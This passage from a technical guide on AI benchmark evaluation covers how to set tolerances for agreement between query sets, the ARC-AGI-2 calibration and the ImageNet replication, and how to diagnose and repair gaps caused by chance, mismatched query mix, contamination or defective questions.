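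The tolerance should also apply to the evaluation scores themselves. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used equivalence tests to compare generated multiple-choice questions with questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but the tests compared quality ratings from two AI judges. Two sets of questions can get equal quality ratings and still differ in difficulty.

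### ARC-AGI-2's calibrated sets

Few benchmarks specify how closely scores on their query sets should agree, but ARC-AGI-2 does. In each task, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a private set for competitions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says on its web page *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that a system's scores on these sets should differ by less than one percentage point if it has not been overfitted, or tuned too closely to particular tasks.

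Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in their technical report *ARC-AGI-2* that the previous version's public evaluation set was generally easier than its private one. To calibrate the new version, they tested candidate tasks on 407 people in 90-minute sessions, paying them for attendance and five dollars for each task they solved. They kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. They then calculated the share of people who solved each task completely and divided the tasks into three sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

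This procedure is careful, but the human data are also subject to chance error. ARC Prize reports that nine or ten people attempted each task on average. With ten people per task and a success rate of 75%, the measured difference between two sets has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Sets that match to within one point for these participants could therefore differ by somewhat more for other people.

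Sets that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI systems either. ARC Prize also used existing AI tests in the calibration, but these can't have contributed much, because in May 2025 the best system in the technical report scored 3% on the semi-private set, and Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. They placed new tasks preferentially in the private sets and kept already public tasks public. If the new tasks differ in a way that affects machines more than people, human testing would not reveal it.

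Even with perfect calibration, actual scores would usually differ by more than a point. For a system that solves about half the tasks, two sets of 120 independent tasks have scores that differ by chance with a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 0.065,

or 6.5 points. One task is worth 0.83 points, so a difference of less than one point means that the system solved the same number of tasks in both sets or just one more in one of them. This would happen only about 15% of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces the chance differences somewhat if the same tasks are hard for people and machines, but not nearly enough to bring them below a point.

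The claim can still be true of expected scores, the averages over many sets built in the same way, and ARC Prize does describe the difference as "expected". But one system's results cannot confirm it. At a score of 50%, an equivalence test with a tolerance of one point would need about 13,500 tasks per set, even if the observed scores were the same. Testing more systems on the same 360 tasks would not solve this, because their results would not be independent.

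This matters most when someone cites a gap between the public and private scores as evidence of overfitting. If a system scores 58% on the public set and 50% on the private one, the gap is only 1.2 standard deviations, even though it is eight times the stated tolerance. The gap would have to reach about 13 points to be significant at the 5% level.

### Cut-offs from other fields

Many evaluators use a conventional cut-off instead of deriving a tolerance. The table shows how much error or disagreement common cut-offs allow. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, falls by 0.02 for every 1% of pairs that change order.

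| Cut-off | Usual purpose | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau of 0.5 or 0.7 | Stability of AI benchmark rankings | 25% or 15% of model pairs change order |
| Kendall's tau of 0.9 | Comparing rankings of search systems | 5% of system pairs change order |
| Reliability of 0.7 or 0.9 | Psychological tests | Errors with a standard deviation of 55% or 32% of that of the scores |
| Gauge error of 30% or 10% | Measuring instruments in factories | Errors with a standard deviation of 30% or 10% of that of the measurements |
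| Half a reported score unit | New editions of exams | A shift of half a point if scores are whole numbers |

#### Rank correlations

The figures of 0.5 and 0.7 come from Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), whose *Benchmark²* is a set of measures of benchmark quality. To measure stability, they draw 100 random samples of a benchmark's questions, rank the models on each, and average Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. They call a stability above 0.7 high and one below 0.5 low, but do not base these boundaries on data or on a decision that the rankings would inform. With the 11 models in their main experiment, a stability of 0.7 means that about eight of the 55 pairs of models change order between two samples, on average.

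The full benchmarks had an average stability of 0.59, and selecting about 35% of the questions raised it to 0.69. But a more stable ranking is not necessarily more accurate. The strictest filter for individual questions gave a perfect stability of 1.00, but the correlation with the full benchmark's ranking fell to 0.87. All the samples also come from the same benchmark, so they provide no evidence about a newly generated set. The cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 are labels for comparing benchmarks and should not serve as tolerances.

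The cut-off of 0.9 in information retrieval, the study of search systems, has a better basis. Researchers rank search systems by how many relevant documents they find, but people disagree about which documents are relevant. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), Ellen Voorhees found in 2000 that rankings based on different people's judgements had correlations of 0.841 to 0.996, averaging 0.938. She concluded that two methods with a correlation above 0.9 are equivalent for practical purposes, because the human judgements do not allow a finer comparison. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) still applies her rule, in this case to an AI judge whose rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with the reference rankings.

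Her method can be used for AI evaluation, but the figure it gives depends on the material. *Overview of EIREX 2010* compared 5,000 random pairs of relevance judgements. The average correlation was about 0.93 for two measures of search quality, but 0.87 for a third and 0.74 for a fourth. With the fourth measure, even two people's judgements would usually fall short of a 0.9 correlation. An evaluator could find the equivalent figure for query sets by repeatedly splitting one large set at random and calculating how well the rankings on the parts agree.

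A high correlation between two rankings is also weak evidence that they put close competitors in the same order. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), the correlation between human and automatic rankings of 75 search systems fell from 0.89 to 0.84 when the 15 weakest systems were excluded. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) kept between 30% and 70% of the questions in five benchmarks and compared the new rankings with the originals. Kendall's tau was between 0.86 and 0.97, but between 22% and 48% of the model pairs that had been within one point of each other changed order. The study selected questions by which model families they favoured, so a random selection would probably have reversed fewer pairs. A buyer choosing between two leading models still needs a tolerance for the gap between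 them and should not rely on a correlation for the whole list.

#### Reliability and relative error

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for psychological tests. Good personality questionnaires reach 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake them after eight weeks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) requires AI judges to have a reliability above 0.7. It cites a psychometric convention for this threshold and does not derive it from how anyone will use the judges' scores.

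The formulas behind reliability apply to AI models as well as to people. If the observed scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, a reliability of 0.7 means a standard error of measurement of 5.5 points, and a reliability of 0.9 means one of 3.2 points. The cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.9 are only conventions, and including very weak models in the group inflates the reliability coefficient. An evaluator should therefore convert the coefficient into a standard error in points and compare that with her tolerance.

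Choi and colleagues use another cut-off for a judge's consistency when its instructions are reworded. They require a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 10%, a limit they say is common in analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology. This limit makes sense for their measure but would work badly for rates. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between query sets. The coefficient of variation is 5% for correct answers and 20% for errors, so the same sets would pass or fail depending on which the evaluator counted.

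#### Exams and factory gauges

Testing bodies use a procedure called equating to adjust for differences in difficulty between editions of an exam. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that an error in the score conversion can affect every candidate. A rule of thumb in the field is to ignore differences smaller than half a reported score unit, because they would round to zero.

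This reasoning also applies to AI evaluation, since a difference too small to appear in the reported score can hardly affect a decision based on it. But this tolerance is rarely achievable. If an evaluator reports whole percentages, the tolerance is half a point, and at a rate of 30%, two sets would need about 45,000 queries each to pass, even with identical scores. The evaluator could instead report scores in coarser units. If the sets agree only to within five points, reporting scores to a tenth of a point suggests more precision than the scores have.

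Factory engineers test a measuring instrument by having several people measure the same parts repeatedly. By convention, an error below 10% is good and one above 30% is unacceptable. If the error is expressed as a share of the standard deviation of all measurements, these limits correspond to reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.91, so an instrument that barely met the psychologists' cut-off of 0.7 would fall far short of the factory standard. The standards differ because of what each field can achieve and how serious its errors are.

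Engineers can also compare the gauge's error with the range of sizes that the product's design permits. This version fits AI evaluation better because the permitted range comes from a decision. Engineers usually treat the error as six standard deviations wide. If the permitted range is ten points wide, the 30% limit allows a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which requires about 8,400 queries per set when the measured rate is 30%. An evaluator can make the same comparison but replace the factory's percentages with her own limit, based on how serious a wrong decision would be.

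## Finding why sets disagree and repairing the test

When scores on two query sets differ by more than the tolerance, the evaluator has to find the cause before changing anything, because different causes need different repairs. In the first example, a model agreed with mistaken users on 19% of one set of 100 queries and 28% of another, a gap with a p-value of 0.13. If each set had 1,000 queries and these two rates stayed the same, the gap would be almost five standard errors and would need an explanation other than chance.

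### The order of the checks

1. Rule out chance, with a test that fits the way the evaluator built the sets. If chance could explain the gap, the remaining checks will mostly turn up accidents.
2. Check the answer keys, the judge and the model version. The quickest way is to run the older set again under today's conditions. If its score moves from 19% to about 28%, the queries are not the cause. One judge should also mark replies from both sets in mixed order, without knowing which set they come from.
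3. Compare what the sets contain: their topics, difficulty, length and tone and, in mathematics, the size of the numbers.
4. Test whether these features explain the gap. Two sets can differ in length without length having any effect on the score.
5. Find out whether the model saw one of the sets in training. This matters most when one set is old and public.
6. Read the queries that contribute most to the difference.

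Reading individual queries comes last because knowing the scores biases the search for faults, as it does in the validity checks on new sets. Mixing the queries from both sets and hiding their origin and results from the reviewer helps reduce this bias.

### Comparing what the sets contain

If every query is labeled by topic and type, the evaluator can compare each label's share across the sets. Without labels, she can group all the queries by meaning and count how many from each set fall into each group. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with test questions about company documents. They grouped the concepts in each document collection and found that the existing question sets they used for comparison had no questions about 31% to 59% of the groups.

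They also measured how evenly a set covers different kinds of user, with the normalised entropy

−(sum of share × log share) / log(number of kinds).

Normalized entropy is 1 if all kinds of query have equal shares and 0 if one kind has all the queries. It helps spot a lopsided set, but it cannot show whether two sets match. If there are only two kinds, a set with 70% explicit queries and one with 30% both have an entropy of 0.88, so the evaluator still has to compare the shares.

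Difficulty is harder to compare because someone first has to measure it. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a model that predicts a question's difficulty from its text, and a generator that writes questions at a chosen difficulty. The paper reports experiments with 22 benchmarks and 172 language models. Such a predictor could show that one set is harder than another before anyone runs them, but it can use only the text of the questions.

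To find out how much of the gap a feature explains, the evaluator should measure the feature's effect within each set. Suppose that in both sets the rate of agreement rises by 2 points for every 100 extra words, and that queries in the second set are 150 words longer on average. Length then accounts for about 3 points of the 9-point gap. If every query in the second set is longer than every query in the first, she cannot separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between the sets. She would need new queries of similar length from both sources.

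A regression can handle several features at once. The evaluator should compare the estimated difference between the sets before and after adding a feature, not just check whether the difference stops being significant. A p-value can cross the significance threshold while the estimate hardly changes, as happened with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. If she tries many features, she also needs to correct for multiple tests.

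### Reweighting the sets

Suppose the queries in the example come in two types. In explicit queries, the user states the wrong fact ("Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?"). In implicit queries, the user takes it for granted ("Which minister's office in Sydney, the capital, should I write to?"). The model goes along with the error in 10% of explicit queries and 40% of implicit ones.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
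|---|---|---|
| Share of explicit queries | 70% | 40% |
| Rate on explicit queries | 10% | 10% |
| Rate on implicit queries | 40% | 40% |
| Score | 19% | 28% |
| Score at equal shares | 25% | 25% |

The scores are 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28. Reweighting replaces each set's own shares with the shares that the specification calls for:

reweighted score = sum of (target share × rate within the type).

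When the two query types are weighted equally, both sets give 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. The mix of types therefore explains the entire gap, and reweighting removes it without any new queries.

The overall rate of 25% is right only if the two types are equally common in the target population. If 80% of real queries were explicit, both sets would give 16%, and if 20% were, both would give 34%. Because the sets agree whatever target shares are used, the evaluator can't use their agreement to work out the right shares, and has to take those from the specification or from data on real use.

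#### When reweighting fails

Reweighting removes the whole gap only if the rates within each type match. Suppose the rate on implicit queries is 50% in set 2, so its score is 34% and the gap is 15 points. At equal shares, the scores are 25% and 30%. The evaluator can divide the gap into two parts:

mix = sum of (change in share × average rate)

rates = sum of (change in rate × average share).

Here the mix of the two query types accounts for 10.5 points and the rates for 4.5. The implicit queries themselves must differ in some way, perhaps in how obvious the error is, and reweighting the two types won't reveal how.

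Two sets can also agree after reweighting by coincidence. If set 2 had rates of 20% on explicit queries and 30% on implicit ones, it would score 25% at equal shares, the same as set 1. But at 80% explicit queries, set 1 would score 16% and set 2 would score 22%. The evaluator should therefore compare the rates for each type before comparing the reweighted totals.

Reweighting cannot make up for a type of query that is missing from both sets. Suppose a fifth of the target population is conversations where the user made the mistake several messages earlier, and neither set contains any. If the other four-fifths have a rate of 25%, the overall rate could be anything from 20% to 40%. Having very few queries of a type causes a milder version of the same problem. If only 10 of 1,000 queries are implicit but they get half the weight, the reweighted score has a standard error of almost eight points.

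The labels also have to be accurate. In the best-known attempt to regenerate a benchmark, most of the disagreement came from small errors in the feature the researchers used for matching.

### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. The program has to choose the right label for each photograph from 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been tuning their programs on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the high scores would not carry over to new images.

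In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet's test set as closely as they could. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. Every program they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

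Chance could not explain this, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most one percentage point. Recht and colleagues considered two other causes: researchers might have adapted their programs to the original test images, or the new images might differ systematically from the old ones. If adaptation were the cause, recent programs, which had been tuned the most, should have improved less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, each one-point gain on the original ImageNet test came with a 1.1-point gain on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. This is good evidence that adaptation was not growing, though it could still have lowered every program's score on the new set by the same amount.

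Recht and colleagues then looked at how they had chosen the images. At least ten workers had judged each candidate, and its selection frequency was the share of them who said that it showed the class in question. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
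|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Random choice among images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source. It was unclear why accuracy dropped most on the set whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

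#### Noise in the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the sets only appeared to match in selection frequency. With about ten workers per image, the measured frequency contains a lot of chance error. An image that 60% of all workers would select has a 17% chance of being selected by at least eight out of ten. The Flickr candidate pool contained many mediocre images, and some got into the new set by chance. The original images had already been selected for quality, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be accurate.

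They compare this to two piles of coins, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keeps only the coins that came up heads every time. The two groups then have identical records, so studying those flips further won't reveal the difference, but flipping the coins again will.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a matched set is a mixture of images like the originals and images like the unfiltered pool. With n workers per image, the share that resembles the pool is

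(α + β) / (n + α + β),

where α and β describe the pool's distribution. For α = β = 2, the values that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, this share is 29% with ten workers and still 9% with 40.

They therefore repeated the measurement with 40 new workers per image. The average selection frequency rose from 71% to 85.2% for the original images and from 73% to 80.7% for the new ones, probably because the second study screened its workers more strictly. The new set had been two points ahead but was now 4.5 points behind.

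Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. With the new measurements, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise, and two methods of correcting for it reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues prefer the 3.6-point figure, which has a margin of error of 1.5 points. After this correction, each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, so the apparent advantage of newer programs also disappeared.

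The first study's data support this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers per image, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise caused it. They give several possible reasons for the remaining 3.6 points. For example, some workers accept more images than others, and the original images had passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones had passed only the second.

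#### Later replies

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to do the full 1,000-class task. The people were equally accurate on the old and new images, while every program did worse on the new ones. The new images may therefore be harder for programs and for online workers who judge many pictures quickly, but not for trained people who take their time.

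A more recent study, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), points to the scoring as a cause of the drop in accuracy. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual score accepts only one label. The study found that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of the 315 programs tested fell by 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and by less than one point for 78 programs.

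The 48% and 16% figures come from separate labelling projects, so some of the difference may reflect how thoroughly each project looked for extra labels. A more generous list of valid labels for the new images would also shrink the gap. Anzaku and colleagues mention that Shankar's group found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%, in samples of 1,000 images from each set.

Anzaku's group also used a measure that scored programs on finding all the valid labels and gave equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels. This measure, a form of reweighting, reduced the drops to between 0 and 6 points. But among images with the same number of labels, the programs usually still did slightly worse on the new set, so the mix of label counts does not fully explain the drops.

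The explanations probably overlap, since workers may hesitate over a photograph that shows several objects. The points that each study explains therefore shouldn't be added together. Noise in the matching is the best-supported explanation, because it predicted the results of new measurements.

### When the model has seen one of the sets

A language model's training data may include a public benchmark, which researchers call contamination. The model's score on that benchmark is then too high, which makes a regenerated set seem harder than it is. Comparing the two scores is not enough to detect contamination, because the new set may really be harder or easier than the old one.

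Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models to correct for this. They run a group of reference models on both sets and fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the old set from its score on the new one. The estimated effect of contamination is

actual score on the old set − score predicted from the new set.

In one illustration, a model scores 72% on the old set and 60% on the new one, a drop of 12 points. Reference models that score 60% on the new set get only about 37% on the old one, so the old set is harder. The model's score on the old set is therefore inflated by an estimated 35 points, the difference between 72% and 37%.

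The type of new set on which a model loses its advantage shows what it has memorised. If its advantage on the old queries disappears when they are paraphrased, the model probably remembers their exact wording. If the advantage remains on paraphrases but disappears on new queries of the same kind, the model has learned the particular questions in the old set. If it disappears only on another benchmark for the same skill, the evidence of memorisation is weaker, because two benchmarks can differ in many legitimate ways.

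Dekoninck and colleagues checked the method on small models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It detected 98% of the models whose performance should not carry over to new questions of the same kind. They also found signs of contamination in several popular models of the time, including Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B.

The method measures contamination relative to other models. If all the reference models had seen the old set to the same extent, the curve would include the effect and the test would detect nothing. The method also depends on the new queries, most of which GPT-4 Turbo wrote or reworded. If those queries happen to suit some models better than others, the rest could look contaminated.

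### Finding defective queries

A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question can shift one set's score. Finding the few bad queries among thousands takes a lot of work, but reviewers can use the results of many models to decide which queries to check first.

One method uses the mixed model described earlier, in which

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the query.

NIST suggests using the difficulty estimates to find potentially problematic questions. The evaluator sorts the queries by estimated difficulty and reads those at both ends. If nearly every model fails a query but similar ones are easy, its answer key may be wrong. If every model solves a query, it may give the answer away. But some queries are just hard, so an extreme estimate alone doesn't justify deleting a query. In a test of behaviour, which has no right answers, "difficulty" means how rarely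 a query triggers the behaviour.

The same estimates can show whether one set is harder as a whole, provided that the same models answered both sets.

A faulty query can have a normal average score. For example, if the answer key contains a common mistake, strong models lose the point and weaker ones gain it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for this pattern in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well overall should also do better on each question, so a question whose results correlate negatively with the total score may be faulty. They applied this and two related statistics to nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

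Defective questions matter most when models are close to a perfect score, because they may then cause most of the remaining errors. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the questions were revised. In the version they analysed, human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid.

No single statistic found all of these 88 questions. The method also assumes that the questions all measure one ability, so a good question can have a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest. If two sets differ because one has more geometry, for example, the flagged questions may simply be the geometry questions.

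Different faults can move the score in opposite directions. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks multiple-choice questions for contamination, shortcuts to the answer and poor writing. On MMLU, the questions it marked as contaminated had an average difficulty of −0.42, compared with −0.06 for the others, so they were easier. Questions with at least two writing flaws averaged −0.14, compared with −0.37 for the rest, so they were harder. Two sets with the same number of faulty questions could therefore get different scores. On two of the five benchmarks, however, the contaminated questions were slightly harder.

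### Choosing the repair

| Cause | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap is no larger than expected for sets of this size | Add independent queries |
| Judge, model version or settings | The gap shrinks when the evaluator reruns both sets together | Fix the conditions and score every set again |
| Unequal make-up | Rates match within each type, but the shares differ | Rebalance the sets |
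| Defective queries | Blind reviewers find more faults in one set | Correct or remove them by one rule for all sets |
| Vague specification | Reviewers disagree about which queries belong in the test | Refine the specification and regenerate every set |
| Contamination | The model does better on the old set than other models' results predict | Stop using that set for the model |
| Behaviour that depends on the type of query | Rates differ between types in the same way in every set | Report a separate score for each type |

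You can rebalance a test by reweighting the existing results or by generating new queries to fill quotas. Reweighting takes less work, but new queries are better if a query type is rare or missing.

The description needs refining when it allows different tests. "The user gets a fact wrong" could cover a wrong date, a doubtful medical opinion or a political claim, and one run of the generator might favour dates while another favours opinions. Rebalancing cannot fix this until someone decides which of these cases belong in the test. The generators in the Bloom experiment were similarly unconstrained, and their questions differed in how politically charged they were.

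Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, describes a more precise approach for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The specification assigns categories and difficulty targets to the testers and sets a standard scoring guide. The chapter warns against confusing a model's refusal of harmless requests with resistance to attacks. A score for "safe refusals" will mean something different on a set of harmless requests than on a set of attacks.

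The evaluator can test a refined specification by asking two people to sort a mixed sample of queries into those that fit it and those that do not. If they often disagree, the wording is still too vague. Refining the specification usually changes the target population, so scores from before and after are not comparable.

Sometimes the sets disagree because the model really does behave differently on them, and the test needs no repair. In the reweighting example, the model accepts 10% of stated errors and 40% of implied ones. A developer trying to fix the problem needs both figures, because the 25% average hides the difference. The evaluator should report all three, along with the share of each kind of error in the average.

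### How a repair can mislead

An evaluator can make almost any two sets agree if she keeps editing them. In the ImageNet replication, models' accuracy on the new set was 3.2 points lower than on the original under one selection rule and 2.1 points higher under another. A rule between the two would have reproduced the original accuracy almost exactly. But the new images would have had an average selection frequency of about 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the original images, so two different sets would have given nearly the same score.

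Leaving out unusual sets has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator generates five sets, discards the highest and lowest scores as outliers, and reports the other three. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest of these three averages 0.99 standard deviations, compared with 1.69 for three sets chosen at random. The reported spread is therefore about 40% smaller than a user of the test would see with three new sets. The evaluator should exclude a set only for a fault she can show without referring to its score, such as a wrong setting in the generator.

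#### Choosing queries by their results

Selecting queries by how models answered them also biases later comparisons. Suppose models A and B each solve 60% of a large pool, their results correlate at 0.4, and each always gives the same answer to the same query. An evaluator who wants a harder test keeps only the queries that A failed. On these queries, A scores 0% and B scores 36%, although the two models are equally good on the full pool.

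If a model's answers vary randomly between runs, queries selected because they triggered a behaviour will seem more likely to trigger it than they are. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of showing an unwanted behaviour on every query, about 100 out of 500 queries will trigger it in a single run. If the evaluator keeps those 100 as a set of "difficult cases", the recorded rate for that set will be 100%, but the rate on the next run will be about 20%.

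The methods for finding defective queries also have this risk. If the evaluator automatically deletes every question with a negative correlation, the rest will look more consistent even if nothing was wrong with the deleted ones. Even in the best case, 16% of the questions that Truong and colleagues flagged had no evident fault. The evaluator should use statistics to choose which queries a reviewer reads, and the reviewer should judge them without seeing the results. It also helps to include some unflagged queries, to measure how often reviewers find faults in ordinary ones.

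The final test should not compare the same models whose results were used to choose the queries. If it must, the evaluator can choose the queries using one run of the models' answers and score the models on a separate run. This removes the bias from random variation in the answers, but a model whose consistent failures determined the choice is still at a disadvantage.

### Testing the repaired procedure on a fresh set

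The evaluator chose the repair to fit the query sets that revealed the problem, so she can't use those sets to confirm that it worked. She needs new sets whose scores did not influence the repair.

Before generating the new sets, she should finalize the repaired specification, the target shares, the rules for removing queries and the tolerance. She then builds at least two sets by the steps described earlier and scores each set once. In the example with explicit and implicit queries, each set would now contain equal numbers of both types. Each would need about 1,130 queries for the sets to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a tolerance of five points, assuming that their true rates are the same.

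Engstrom's group used the same safeguard on the original ImageNet data. They matched images using five workers' votes and set the other votes aside. The votes used for matching overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with those set aside.

If the fresh sets agree, the evaluator can use the repaired procedure, but she should publish the scores from the earlier sets and say what she changed. If they disagree, she can look for another cause, but she will need another fresh set to test the next repair. After several failed attempts, it may be more honest to accept that the score varies between sets and report the spread as part of the result.
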